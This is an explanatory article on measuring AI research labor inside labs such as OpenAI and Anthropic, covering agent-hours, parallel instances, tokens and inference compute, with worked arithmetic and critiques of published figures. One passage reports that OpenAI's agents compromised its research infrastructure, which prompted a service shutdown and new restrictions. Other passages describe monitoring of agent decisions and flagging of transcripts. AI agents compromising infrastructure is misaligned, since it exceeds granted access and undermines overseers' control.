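# Counting AI research labor: agent-hours, parallel instances, tokens and inference compute

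## What machine labor in an AI laboratory consists of

Machine labor in an AI laboratory is the work that AI systems do on the laboratory's own research and engineering. AI laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are organizations that develop AI models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this work moved increasingly from people to AI at one company. Until 2023 people wrote all the code, then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they passed whole files and later whole tasks to agents. An agent is an AI model running in a loop with tools, such as a code editor and a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. This labor has no single natural unit, so one can count the hours that agents run, the number running at once, the text they process or the computation they use.

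OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor in the research organization, counting eight hours of runtime as one agent-workday. Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on September 17, and Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* cites its count of about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August.

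### How an agent does research work

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, divides the tasks of AI research between the two main research jobs at the leading companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get computing hardware. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs and collect datasets. The report lists engineering, especially coding, among the areas where AI systems appeared to provide the most value.

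An agent runs on a language model, which reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often only part of a word. The model takes in the text so far, produces one more token, and repeats the step with that token added. Running a trained model this way is called inference, while training is the earlier process that sets the model's internal numbers. Both require compute, meaning computation on specialized chips. Engineers measure compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour).

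A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a program that executes each command the model writes, appends the result to the text and runs the model again.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why an experiment gives strange results. The agent opens the code and logs, meaning that the surrounding program copies them into the text the model reads. The agent then changes a few lines, launches a new run and waits, which may take seconds or many hours. The model produces no tokens during the wait, although the experiment may occupy many chips. When the results arrive, the agent reads them and either tries something else or reports back. The researcher can also correct or redirect the agent during the task, which is called an intervention. OpenAI found that its agents still need significant steering of this kind, especially on more complex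 tasks.

Anthropic reports a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude, the company's model, to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the cluster of machines. The agent worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it isolated the debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the failure and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, including whatever time the agent spent waiting for jobs to start and fail.

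One trained model can serve many tasks at once. Each running copy of an agent, with its own task and working memory, is an instance. Ten researchers who each start one agent have ten instances, even if all ten use the same model. An instance can also start other instances, called subagents, and give them parts of its task. A researcher who starts one agent may therefore have a dozen instances running an hour later, and whoever compiles the statistics has to decide whether to count them as one agent or twelve.

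Laboratories also use AI in research without running agents. Toner and colleagues say that laboratories now use language models as judges at massive scale, to filter training data or grade solutions to problems. A model that grades a million answers, with one short reply for each, uses a lot of inference compute but may add no agent runtime.

OpenAI sorted the tokens of its researchers' coding agents using a scheme from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The scheme divides research into deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. This suggests that most machine labor at OpenAI is engineering work. Token share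 is a crude guide, since a half-page plan can matter more to a project than a thousand lines of code.

### Input, output and outcome

Hours, tokens and compute are inputs to research, the labor that a laboratory supplies. The outputs are the code and experiments this labor produces, and the outcome the laboratory wants from them is better models. Inputs, outputs and outcomes can be only loosely connected, as when a gardener works long hours and plants many rows but harvests little.

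An Anthropic project of April 2026 shows how much the input, output and outcome of machine labor can differ. The company gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another. Their input was 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of compute, and the hours would have been the same if they had found nothing. Their output was a set of experiments they designed themselves and a result that Anthropic could score. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance on its own and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, whereas two human researchers had recovered about 23% in about a week. The outcome is much less clear because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale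 models, and people had chosen the problem and created the scoring rubric.

Outputs are closer to the goal than hours and still countable. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish some output figures, but warn against reading much into them. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic considers this almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown significantly since 2025, so the increase cannot be attributed to agents alone. OpenAI also cautions that as automation proceeds, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. If agents make coding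 ten times faster but don't help researchers choose experiments, a laboratory's output of code will increase much more than its rate of progress.

Outcomes are even harder to record. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attempted to do so from outside in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so the data fit both a moderate acceleration and a near tripling. Benchmark scores are also only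 a proxy for model quality. METR judged that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR itself describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations.

Recording inputs is comparatively routine. The computers that run agents can log when each instance starts and stops, and laboratories that sell access to their models already meter tokens for billing. These records still have gaps. OpenAI cautions that its metrics cover most, but not all, use of coding agents, because the tools change so quickly.

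### Quantities at one moment and over time

Input can be measured at a single moment or over a period. Concurrency is the number of instances running at the same moment, which a laboratory may report as an average or a peak. An agent-hour is one instance running for one hour of clock time, and agent-hours add up over a day or a month. Similarly, kilowatts measure the electrical power in use at a given moment, and kilowatt-hours measure the total energy used over a period.

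Agent-hours and concurrency are easy to confuse because both can be given as large numbers of "agents". One hundred instances running for four hours supply 400 agent-hours, and so do 400 instances running for one hour, but the second case has four times the concurrency. Concurrency also doesn't determine how many separate instances have existed. A steady count of 100 could be the same 100 instances running all day or thousands of short-lived ones replacing each other every few minutes.

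Tokens and inference compute accumulate over time, as agent-hours do, so a figure for either means little without the period it covers. A billion tokens per day is far more work than a billion tokens per year.

### Why people want the inputs counted

Headcount used to be a fair indication of a laboratory's research effort. Researchers differ in skill and in the hardware they have, but each can supply only about one working day per day, so doubling the research staff roughly doubled the research labor. Headcount is no longer a fair indication when researchers use agents, because the same hundred people can direct a few agent-hours a day or many thousands.

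At Anthropic, for example, the hours of interactive AI agents outnumbered those of employees by 6 to 1 by August 2026, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). While agent hours were growing, junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the company's hiring. Hiring data alone would show this change in the mix of jobs but miss most of the hours. The ratio covers the whole company, not just research, and it does not mean that agents did six times as much work as employees, since an hour of agent runtime is not equivalent to an hour of human effort.

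Another reason to count agent labor is that AI progress could accelerate sharply and take outsiders by surprise if AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Toner and colleagues warn that this might happen inside companies with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside. They say public information about it depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. A steep rise in agent labor could be an early sign of such an acceleration, but it would not be proof. It might not even settle the argument, because the workshop's participants disagreed about how AI research works, and Toner and colleagues acknowledge that new data may not be enough to reconcile their views.

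Oversight is a more immediate reason to count machine labor, because somebody may have to check the results, however much or little they contribute to progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies may need to know whether human review keeps pace with AI output, and that policymakers have to decide what to make companies report. Its proposed metrics include researcher headcount and the distribution of compute. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce.

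The companies offer similar reasons for publishing. OpenAI wants an informed public debate and thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI. Anthropic wants to give the public and governments better visibility, and it plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations monitor key metrics from within the company. Such checks would be useful, but agent-hours would still measure input, so an agent that repeats the same failed command all night would add as many as one that solves the problem in the same time.

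### An invented laboratory

An invented laboratory makes it easier to compare the measures. Over one 24-hour day, its 100 researchers work 8 hours each, and its agents run for a total of 2,400 hours, with a peak of 400 instances at once. The agents spend half of their runtime generating text and half waiting, and they attempt 600 tasks.

| Measure | What it counts | Size of the invented laboratory's day |
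|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | Clock time, added up over all instances | 2,400 |
| Agents running at once | Instances at a single moment | 400 at the peak |
| Tokens | Text that the agents read and write | What they write in 1,200 hours of generation, plus all that they read |
| Inference compute | Computation spent on running the model | The operations, or chip-hours, needed to process those tokens |

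The rows for tokens and inference compute contain no numbers because runtime alone does not determine them. A model that writes twice as fast produces twice as much text in the same 1,200 hours, and a larger model generally needs more arithmetic for each token. Two laboratories could therefore report the same agent-hours but use very different hardware. The 600 tasks have no row because one task may take five minutes and another all night, so the number of tasks does not measure labor. It does not measure output either, because some attempts will fail.

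## Agent-hours: how long agents run

A laboratory's agent-hours are the running times of all its instances added together. If an instance starts at time s and ends at time e, its runtime is e − s, and the total H for n instances is

H = (e₁ − s₁) + (e₂ − s₂) + … + (eₙ − sₙ).

Suppose one instance runs from 9:00 to 10:30, another from 9:15 to 9:45 and a third from 14:00 to 20:00. Together they supply 1.5 + 0.5 + 6 = 8 agent-hours, although the first two overlap and nothing runs between 10:30 and 14:00. A daily total includes only the part of each runtime that falls within that day, so an instance that runs from 18:00 until 9:00 the next morning adds six hours to the first day and nine to the next.

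Dividing H by eight gives agent-workdays, and dividing those by human workdays gives the ratio of machine runtime to human labor. In the invented laboratory, 2,400 agent-hours make 300 agent-workdays. The 100 researchers supplied 100 human workdays, so the ratio is 3. The eight-hour day is a convention borrowed from human employment, and a single instance that ran for 24 hours would supply three agent-workdays.

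The formula must also specify whether subagents count. If an agent runs for two hours and during that time starts five subagents that run for an hour each, the total is seven agent-hours with the subagents and two without them. The seven hours may include time that one agent spent waiting for the others.

### OpenAI's figure of 3.1

The 3.1 ratio of agent runtime to human labor in OpenAI's September post dates from mid-August 2026. Before June, total agent runtime in the research organization was below total human labor, so the ratio more than tripled over the summer. Since a research staff rarely changes much in so short a time, most of the increase probably came from growth in agent runtime.

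Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, converts the figure back into hours: 3.1 × 8 = 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, or about one agent running day and night for each person in the research organization. But the researcher at the 90th percentile spends more than ten times as much on agents as the median researcher, so the typical person probably ran far fewer than 24.8 agent-hours and a minority ran several times as many.

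OpenAI gives two caveats about its metrics. It counts every member of the research organization as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. The ratio for scientists and engineers alone could be higher or lower, depending on how much the support staff use agents. For example, if 20 of the 100 people in the invented laboratory never started an agent, the other 80 would have 3.75 agent-workdays each.

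The other caveat is that the records of agent use have gaps, so the true ratio should be somewhat above 3.1. It would be about 3.4 if the records covered 90% of runtime and 3.9 if they covered 80%. These gaps have little effect on the trend unless coverage changes. If coverage rose from 70% to 90% while actual runtime stayed the same, the published ratio would rise by 29%.

OpenAI does not explain how it treats weekends. At a ratio of 3.1, a person who works five days a week accounts for 5 × 24.8 = 124 agent-hours. If that total includes all weekend runtime, it equals about three quarters of one agent running continuously through a 168-hour week. If OpenAI counted agents only on working days, the weekend hours would be additional. It is also unclear whether an agent adds runtime while it waits for an experiment or sits idle between requests. Jungco relays a claim that the 3.1 includes subagents,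 but OpenAI mentions subagents only when it explains how it counts agents running at the same time.

Mid-August was an unusual time to measure agent runtime. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that provides isolated software environments for training. It restored the service with significant restrictions, and on August 7 it added further restrictions for Astra, its newest model. Teams had to rework how they ran experiments. These disruptions may have increased agent runtime, since there was more to fix, or reduced it, since there were fewer training runs to look after.

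A later figure makes it unlikely that 3.1 was just a temporary peak. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published an update that it calls a broader but still partial picture. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that each researcher was by then running the equivalent of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the starting value as 0.5.

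The rise from 3.1 to 5.7 is not the true growth rate, because OpenAI changed the denominator from human workdays to calendar days. To compare the two figures, assume a five-day week and otherwise identical rules:

- If the 3.1 already included weekend runtime, or if agents did nothing on weekends, the August figure corresponds to 3.1 × 5/7 = 2.2 agent-workdays per calendar day.
- If agents ran as much on weekends as on weekdays and OpenAI left the weekends out, it corresponds to 3.1 per calendar day.

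Runtime per researcher therefore grew by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6 from mid-August to the autumn. Even the lower end would be rapid growth for about two months, but the range is wide given that computers log runtime to the second. The new level is 5.7 × 8 = 45.6 agent-hours per researcher per day, equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock, seven days a week.

### Three clocks

The formula does not specify when an instance starts and ends. A session is open from when a person starts an agent until someone closes it, including any time the agent spends waiting for a new instruction. Here, the agent's process counts as running while it carries out a request, including while its commands execute. The model generates text during only part of that time.

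Suppose a researcher opens a session at 9:00 and closes it at 17:00. The agent works on one request from 9:00 to 10:00 and on another from 11:00 to 14:00. During those four hours the model generates text for 90 minutes in total.

| Clock | Agent-hours in the example | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Session open | 8 | Seeing how long agents keep their access to files and machines |
| Process running | 4 | Comparing agents with a human working day, which also includes waiting |
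| Text being generated | 1.5 | Estimating the load on the chips that run the model |

The process clock is the most sensible of the three for comparing agents with human labor. Companies don't subtract the minutes an employee spends waiting for a program to finish, so subtracting them for agents would undercount their labor relative to humans'. The session clock counts too much, since a researcher who forgets to close a window would add 16 agent-hours overnight. The session clock is more useful for security, because an idle agent may still hold passwords or permissions.

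At least one OpenAI figure seems to use the process clock. *How agents are transforming work* (2026) measures the daily runtime of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in hours of "agent turns". A turn ordinarily lasts from a person's request to the agent's final reply, so the measure excludes idle time between requests. By June 2026 the top 1% of daily users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of turns (7.5 agent-workdays) per day, spread over several parallel agents. These users came from the whole company, so the number is not an upper end for the research organization. OpenAI's September post doesn't specify whether the 3.1 figure also measures turns.

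The choice of clock can matter more than any caveat that OpenAI gives. The invented laboratory's 2,400 hours are process hours, and its agents spend half of them generating text. Using the generation clock therefore lowers its ratio from 3 to 1.5. If its researchers leave sessions open for twice as long as the agents work, using the session clock raises the ratio from 3 to 6. Two laboratories with identical agents and workloads could therefore publish ratios that differ by a factor of four.

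### Waiting, loops and faster chips

Even with a fixed clock, runtime can depend on how the developer built the tool, not only on how much work the agents do. If an agent spends 20 minutes preparing a training run, waits six hours for the run to finish and then spends 10 minutes reading the results, the process clock gives 6.5 agent-hours. The developer could instead let the agent stop after launching the run and have the computer start a new instance to read the results when the run ends. The same work would then total half an agent-hour, one-thirteenth as much.

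Monitoring, one of the growing uses of agents at OpenAI, makes this problem worse. An agent that checks on a week-long training run every ten minutes could log 168 agent-hours, or 21 agent-workdays, while reading only a few lines each time. Those hours can still be useful, because if the run crashes overnight and the agent restarts it, the laboratory saves hours of expensive chip time. But watching and debugging are very different kinds of work, and a total that mixes them will grow quickly when researchers hand over more of the watching to agents.

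Switching to the generation clock removes most of the waiting in the earlier example, but that clock still counts the time an agent spends stuck in a loop, because the model keeps producing text throughout. Only someone who looks at the results can tell that this time was wasted. Good management can even lower reported agent-hours. A laboratory that automatically stops stuck agents after one hour will report fewer than one that lets them run all night, though it loses no useful work.

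Serving speed, meaning how fast the hardware and software produce the model's text, distorts runtime in a less obvious way. If the invented laboratory's model runs twice as fast, the same text takes 600 hours to generate instead of 1,200. The waiting still takes 1,200 hours because the experiments don't run any faster. The total drops to 1,800 agent-hours and the ratio from 3 to 2.25, so labor appears to have fallen by a quarter even though the agents completed the same tasks and wrote the same text.

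In general, if G is the time spent generating text, W the time spent waiting and k the factor by which generation speeds up, the new total is

H = W + G/k.

Gains in speed of this size are realistic. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports tests of Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom inference chip, on three public models. The delay from request to finished answer was 1.7 to 3.6 times lower than on the commercial systems it was compared with. If agents sped up by the same factors, the invented laboratory's ratio would fall to between 2.4 and 1.9. This is only an illustration, because chip tests with public models may not carry over to a laboratory's own agents. The distortion also works in reverse when too many agents share the same chips, because queueing makes each task take longer and so raises agent-hours.

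Researchers may respond to faster agents by giving them more to do, which again hides the change. The invented laboratory's 600 tasks took four agent-hours each on average, and at double speed they take three. If the researchers fill the freed time with more tasks, the agents attempt 800 in the same 2,400 agent-hours. The published ratio stays at 3 after the upgrade, even though the agents attempt a third more tasks. Better models can have the same effect if they need fewer attempts to complete a task.

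Human hours are also hard to count. If the researchers in the invented laboratory spend three of their eight hours a day on meetings, email and lunch, they do 500 hours of concentrated research, and the agents run for 4.8 hours per hour of it. If they work ten hours a day, the agents run for 2.4 hours per human hour. Neither adjustment is obviously better. Researchers use some meetings to decide what the agents should do next, so excluding meetings would leave out some of the most valuable human work.

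### Duration and work

Despite these problems, agent-hours have advantages. They require only two timestamps per instance and no judgment about how difficult or useful a task was. Teams' agent-hours can be added to get the organization's total, but their peak numbers of concurrent instances can't, because teams may peak at different times. And unlike spending, agent-hours don't change just because a model's price does.

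The measure works best for comparisons over time within one company. If waiting always makes up half of an organization's runtime, then a doubling of runtime means a doubling of active time. Missing records or a broad definition of "researcher" don't distort the growth rate either, as long as they stay the same. OpenAI's growth from below one to 3.1 is therefore better evidence than the number 3.1 itself. However, the mix of tasks was changing during the same months, so some of the growth may come from agents that mostly wait. A company can also easily interrupt its own series by changing its method, as happened with the switch to calendar days in November.

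Comparisons between companies are much weaker. Anthropic's company-wide ratio for interactive agents is 6 to 1, apparently twice OpenAI's, but the two companies shouldn't be ranked on these numbers unless they measured time the same way, counted the same staff and applied the same rule for subagents.

The main objection to agent-hours is that they measure how long agents run, not how much work they do. The press began to confuse the two almost immediately. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that OpenAI's agents produce "more than three days of research output" for every day its researchers work, but OpenAI had reported only runtime. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, rejects the related claim that research had become three times faster, because the figure does not measure discoveries, successful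 experiments or improvements in models. Jungco also says that it does not measure scientific output.

The phrase "agent-workdays of effort" in OpenAI's post makes the confusion more likely, because a workday of effort sounds like a day's worth of results. Friar, the company's finance chief, repeated the ratio two days later in an argument about the business value of AI. She gave the month and the eight-hour convention, but did not mention the broad definition of "researcher" or the gaps in the records.

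Kahn's article also confuses estimated human hours with agent-hours. It describes OpenAI's finding about interventions as applying to tasks "that took agents between four and eight hours", but in OpenAI's post those hours are an estimate of how long a person would need for the task. The agent's own runtime may have been much shorter or longer. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, also uses estimated human hours. It reports that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This suggests that people are delegating larger tasks, but the estimates cannot be added to agent-hours or subtracted from them.

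Critics of the 3.1 figure mostly worry that it exaggerates what agents contribute, and it does count time agents spend waiting or stuck in loops. But it can also understate their contribution. An agent that takes 20 minutes to finish a task that would take a person eight hours adds only a third of an agent-hour to the total. No fixed discount can correct for both errors, because the balance between them depends on which tasks the agents do and how fast the model runs that month.

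## Parallel instances: how many agents run at once

The start and end times that give a laboratory its agent-hours also give its concurrency, which goes up by one when an instance starts and down by one when an instance ends. The average over a period follows directly from the agent-hours:

average concurrency = agent-hours ÷ hours elapsed

The invented laboratory uses 2,400 agent-hours in 24 hours, so it runs an average of 100 instances, a quarter of its peak of 400. For example, it might run 400 instances for four hours and 40 for the other twenty (4 × 400 + 20 × 40 = 2,400). The laboratory could truthfully report either the average of 100 or the peak of 400 as the number of agents it runs at once.

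The average number of instances measures labor, since it equals agent-hours divided by the length of the period. The peak indicates how much hardware a laboratory needs to run every agent without a queue. The measured peak also depends on how often readings are taken. If 400 instances run for ten minutes of an hour and 40 run for the other fifty, readings every second show a peak of 400, but hourly averages show only 100.

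The same formula can also estimate how long a project took. Nine agents worked in parallel on Anthropic's April project on supervising stronger models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If all nine ran without a break, they completed their 800 cumulative agent-hours in about 89 hours (800 ÷ 9), a little under four days.

### Little's law

Average concurrency also equals the rate at which instances start multiplied by how long they last. This result from the study of queues is known as Little's law:

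L = λ × W

Here L is the average concurrency, λ the number of instances started per hour and W their mean duration in hours. If each of the invented laboratory's 600 tasks uses one instance, 25 instances start per hour and run for four hours on average, so L = 25 × 4 = 100. The law follows in this case because agent-hours equal the number of instances times their mean duration, and dividing both sides by the hours elapsed gives L = λW.

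The result is exact if every instance starts and ends within the period. Instances that run past midnight cause an error in a single day's figure, but the error shrinks as the period gets longer. The timing of the starts affects only the peak. If the researchers launched all 600 tasks at nine in the morning and the last one finished before midnight, the average would still be 100, but the peak would be 600.

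Little's law implies that average concurrency can double without anyone starting more agents, if agents run twice as long on average. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that among the longest sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. If the mean duration had grown as much and people had started sessions at the same rate, average concurrency would have risen by at least 80%. But the longest sessions are a poor guide to the mean, so the actual effect could be much smaller.

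### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August Anthropic counted roughly 30,000 agents at any one time doing research and engineering work on its most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports "over 30,000" agents at the company. Any agents on other platforms would be additional. "At any one time" suggests an average or usual level, but neither article explains how Anthropic calculated the number.

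If 30,000 is the average over all 24 hours, the agents supplied 30,000 × 24 = 720,000 agent-hours a day, or 90,000 agent-workdays. The total is lower if 30,000 applies only to busy hours and usage falls at night. If 30,000 were a peak and the average were a quarter of it, as in the invented laboratory, the agents would have supplied 180,000 agent-hours a day.

Anthropic also monitored more than a billion agent decisions in August, which provides a rough check. If all 30,000 agents ran constantly, they worked 720,000 × 31 = 22.3 million agent-hours that month, and each made about 45 decisions per hour, or one every 80 seconds. That pace is plausible for an agent that writes commands and waits for the results. But the check is too weak to show that all 30,000 were running. If nine in ten were idle at any moment, the rest would have made a decision every eight seconds, which is fast but possible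 when the commands are short.

The check also assumes that both figures cover the same agents. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) presents the billion decisions as part of an analysis of the 30,000 agents. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports them together with the screening of those agents' actions. Both figures therefore probably cover the same agents, but neither article rules out that the billion includes decisions from other platforms. In that case, the rate on the main platform would be below 45.

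Other monitoring data fit less well. According to Mint, a separate system that reviews agents' activity afterwards flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and Infobae puts the rate at one to two cases per 1,000. If those cases are transcripts, the system reviews 50 to 100 million of them a week. If each transcript recorded one instance on the main platform, about 300,000 to 600,000 instances would start every hour. By Little's law, they would last three to six minutes on average, and each would contain two to five decisions. Research agents probably don't work in such short bursts, so many transcripts may be fragments of longer sessions or come from a wider group of agents than the 30,000.

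The ratio of agents to employees raises a similar problem. Wilmers and colleagues put the hours worked by Anthropic's interactive agents in August at six times those of its employees. At that ratio, 90,000 agent-workdays a day would require 15,000 employees working every day of the week. In 2025 Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* put the combined staff of all the frontier laboratories, which develop the most advanced models, at around 10,000. Anthropic has presumably grown since then, but probably not to 15,000 employees. Many of the 30,000 agents may therefore have no person interacting with them, such as subagents or scheduled jobs, or they may not run around the clock.

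### OpenAI's count of researchers

In its September post, OpenAI counts the researchers who use "highly concurrent workflows", for example by running four or more agents at once, instead of counting the agents. It uses each person's peak number of simultaneous agents for the day, including the agents the person started and any subagents launched from those. OpenAI charts the number of these researchers but describes it in the text only as increasing.

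Counting the researchers who run more than a threshold number of agents at once is a reasonable way to measure how widely researchers have adopted parallel work. A few very heavy users can raise a laboratory's total concurrency, but each adds only one to this count. However, the count ignores how far each researcher is above the threshold, so a researcher with four agents can count the same as one with 400.

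The two kinds of count are only loosely connected. The invented laboratory's peak of 400 could consist of four agents for each of its 100 researchers, in which case all 100 meet the threshold, or of 103 agents for one researcher and three for each of the others, in which case only one does. Conversely, if each researcher ran four agents for ten minutes, with no overlap between researchers, all 100 would count as highly concurrent users although the laboratory never ran more than four agents at once.

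Counting subagents makes the measure sensitive to software changes. If an update led an agent to split its work among three subagents by default, a researcher who started a single agent would reach the four-agent threshold without working any differently. Because the measure uses the daily peak, the four agents would only need to overlap for a moment.

The published figures from Anthropic and OpenAI therefore differ in almost every respect:

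| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure counts | Agents | Researchers |
| Time | "At any one time" in August | Each researcher's daily peak |
| Subagents | Unclear from press reports | Included |
| Scope | Research and engineering on the most-used internal platform | The research organization, including support staff |

Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how many agents each OpenAI researcher ran and when. OpenAI's runtime figures allow a better comparison. Its November figure equals an average of 1.9 agents running at once per researcher. At that rate, OpenAI would need almost 16,000 researchers to average 30,000 agents. Anthropic may run far more agents per person, or its count may include automated agents that OpenAI's records of researchers' coding agents leave out.

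### What counts as one instance

Concurrency figures, like agent-hours, depend on whether they include subagents. In an extreme case, 30,000 instances could be about 2,700 agents with ten subagents each. The count of 2,700 better indicates how many assignments people have handed out, while the count of 30,000 is more relevant to monitoring because every subagent can take its own actions.

ZenML's *Evolution of Agentic Infrastructure* describes four states for a session on Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents in the cloud: idle while waiting for a user, running, rescheduling after an error, and terminated. Whether an idle session counts toward concurrency depends on the choice of clock, as with agent-hours.

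If a laboratory excludes idle time, counting a resumed session as a new instance does not change the average number of instances running at once. It raises the number of starts and lowers the mean duration by the same factor, so their product in Little's law stays the same. It does increase the total number of agents the laboratory counts as having used, because each resumption adds one.

The hardware also makes "copies" of a model ambiguous. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) from memory, and it can use one reading for many requests at once, which engineers call batching. One copy of the model loaded onto a group of chips can thus serve dozens of agents. In the invented laboratory, an average of 100 agents are running, but only 50 are generating text because agents spend half their time waiting. If each loaded copy can process 25 requests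 at once, two copies are enough on average. The number of AIs running could then mean the 100 agents, the 50 active requests or the two loaded copies.

The first number is concurrency. Batch size is not a substitute, because it leaves out agents that are waiting and includes requests that don't come from agents, such as requests to grade answers.

### How many agents a laboratory could run

Estimates of how many agents a laboratory could run are much higher than the published counts. The essay *Counting AGIs* opens with a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the resources used to train a powerful model could later run millions of instances of it. It also quotes an estimate that about 300,000 copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could run in parallel at 10 words per second each.

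The usual method is to divide the available inference capacity C by the capacity c that one worker needs:

N = C ÷ c

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, by Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), applies this method to tokens. They put OpenAI's computing capacity at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, and assumed that around 44% of it, or 480,000, served inference. At 5% to 30% of the chips' theoretical speed, that capacity can perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. They considered GPT-5, which probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the result is roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

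They also estimated the number of tokens from usage. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for developers who use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, come to 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

The divisor, the number of tokens equivalent to one person's workday, was harder to choose. If people think at 380 words per minute, they process about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and 19 trillion tokens would match 80 million workers. But a model may need more tokens than a person for the same work. On software tasks from METR that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or 800,000 to 8 million per workday. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would match 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the methods and estimated a median of 7 million workers,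 with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Most of the disagreement between the methods comes from c. Estimates of OpenAI's total computing capacity vary by less than a factor of two, from 800,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but going from 240,000 to 8 million tokens per worker changes the number of workers by a factor of 33. An older approach, which sets c equal to the computing power of a human brain (assumed to be 10¹⁵ operations per second), gives only about 100,000 workers on the same hardware. In their abstract, Denain and colleagues write of "tens of millions" of workers, several times their own median.

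The calculation also counts workers rather than instances. It estimates how many people's daily work the tokens could match on tasks that AI can already do, so one instance of a faster model would count as several workers. For concurrency, c has to be the speed of one instance. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million per second. If each instance wrote 50 tokens per second, an illustrative speed, 4.4 million instances could generate text at the same time. If agents spent half their runtime waiting, as in the invented laboratory, about 8.8 million could be running at once. This leaves out the compute needed to read text, which can be considerable for agents. A later model of the world's token supply, in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, calculates the time for reading input and writing output separately.

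OpenAI's capacity has grown since the estimate was made. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI at 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, up from 386,000 in 2024. If the inference share and all other assumptions stayed the same, replacing 1.1 million with 1.7 million would raise the hardware-based part of the estimate by about 55%.

Arithmetic speed may be the wrong basis for such an update, because agents on long tasks also need a lot of memory. Chips must store intermediate results for the text each agent has read, and moving those results in and out of memory can take longer than the arithmetic. According to the summary of a November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

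An October 2026 report, summarized in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions if they used efficient open models. Unlike the 7 million, this estimate counts agents running at the same time, but it covers the whole world. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to another summary on the same page. If they had the same share of the memory, they could together run about 7 to 51 million agents.

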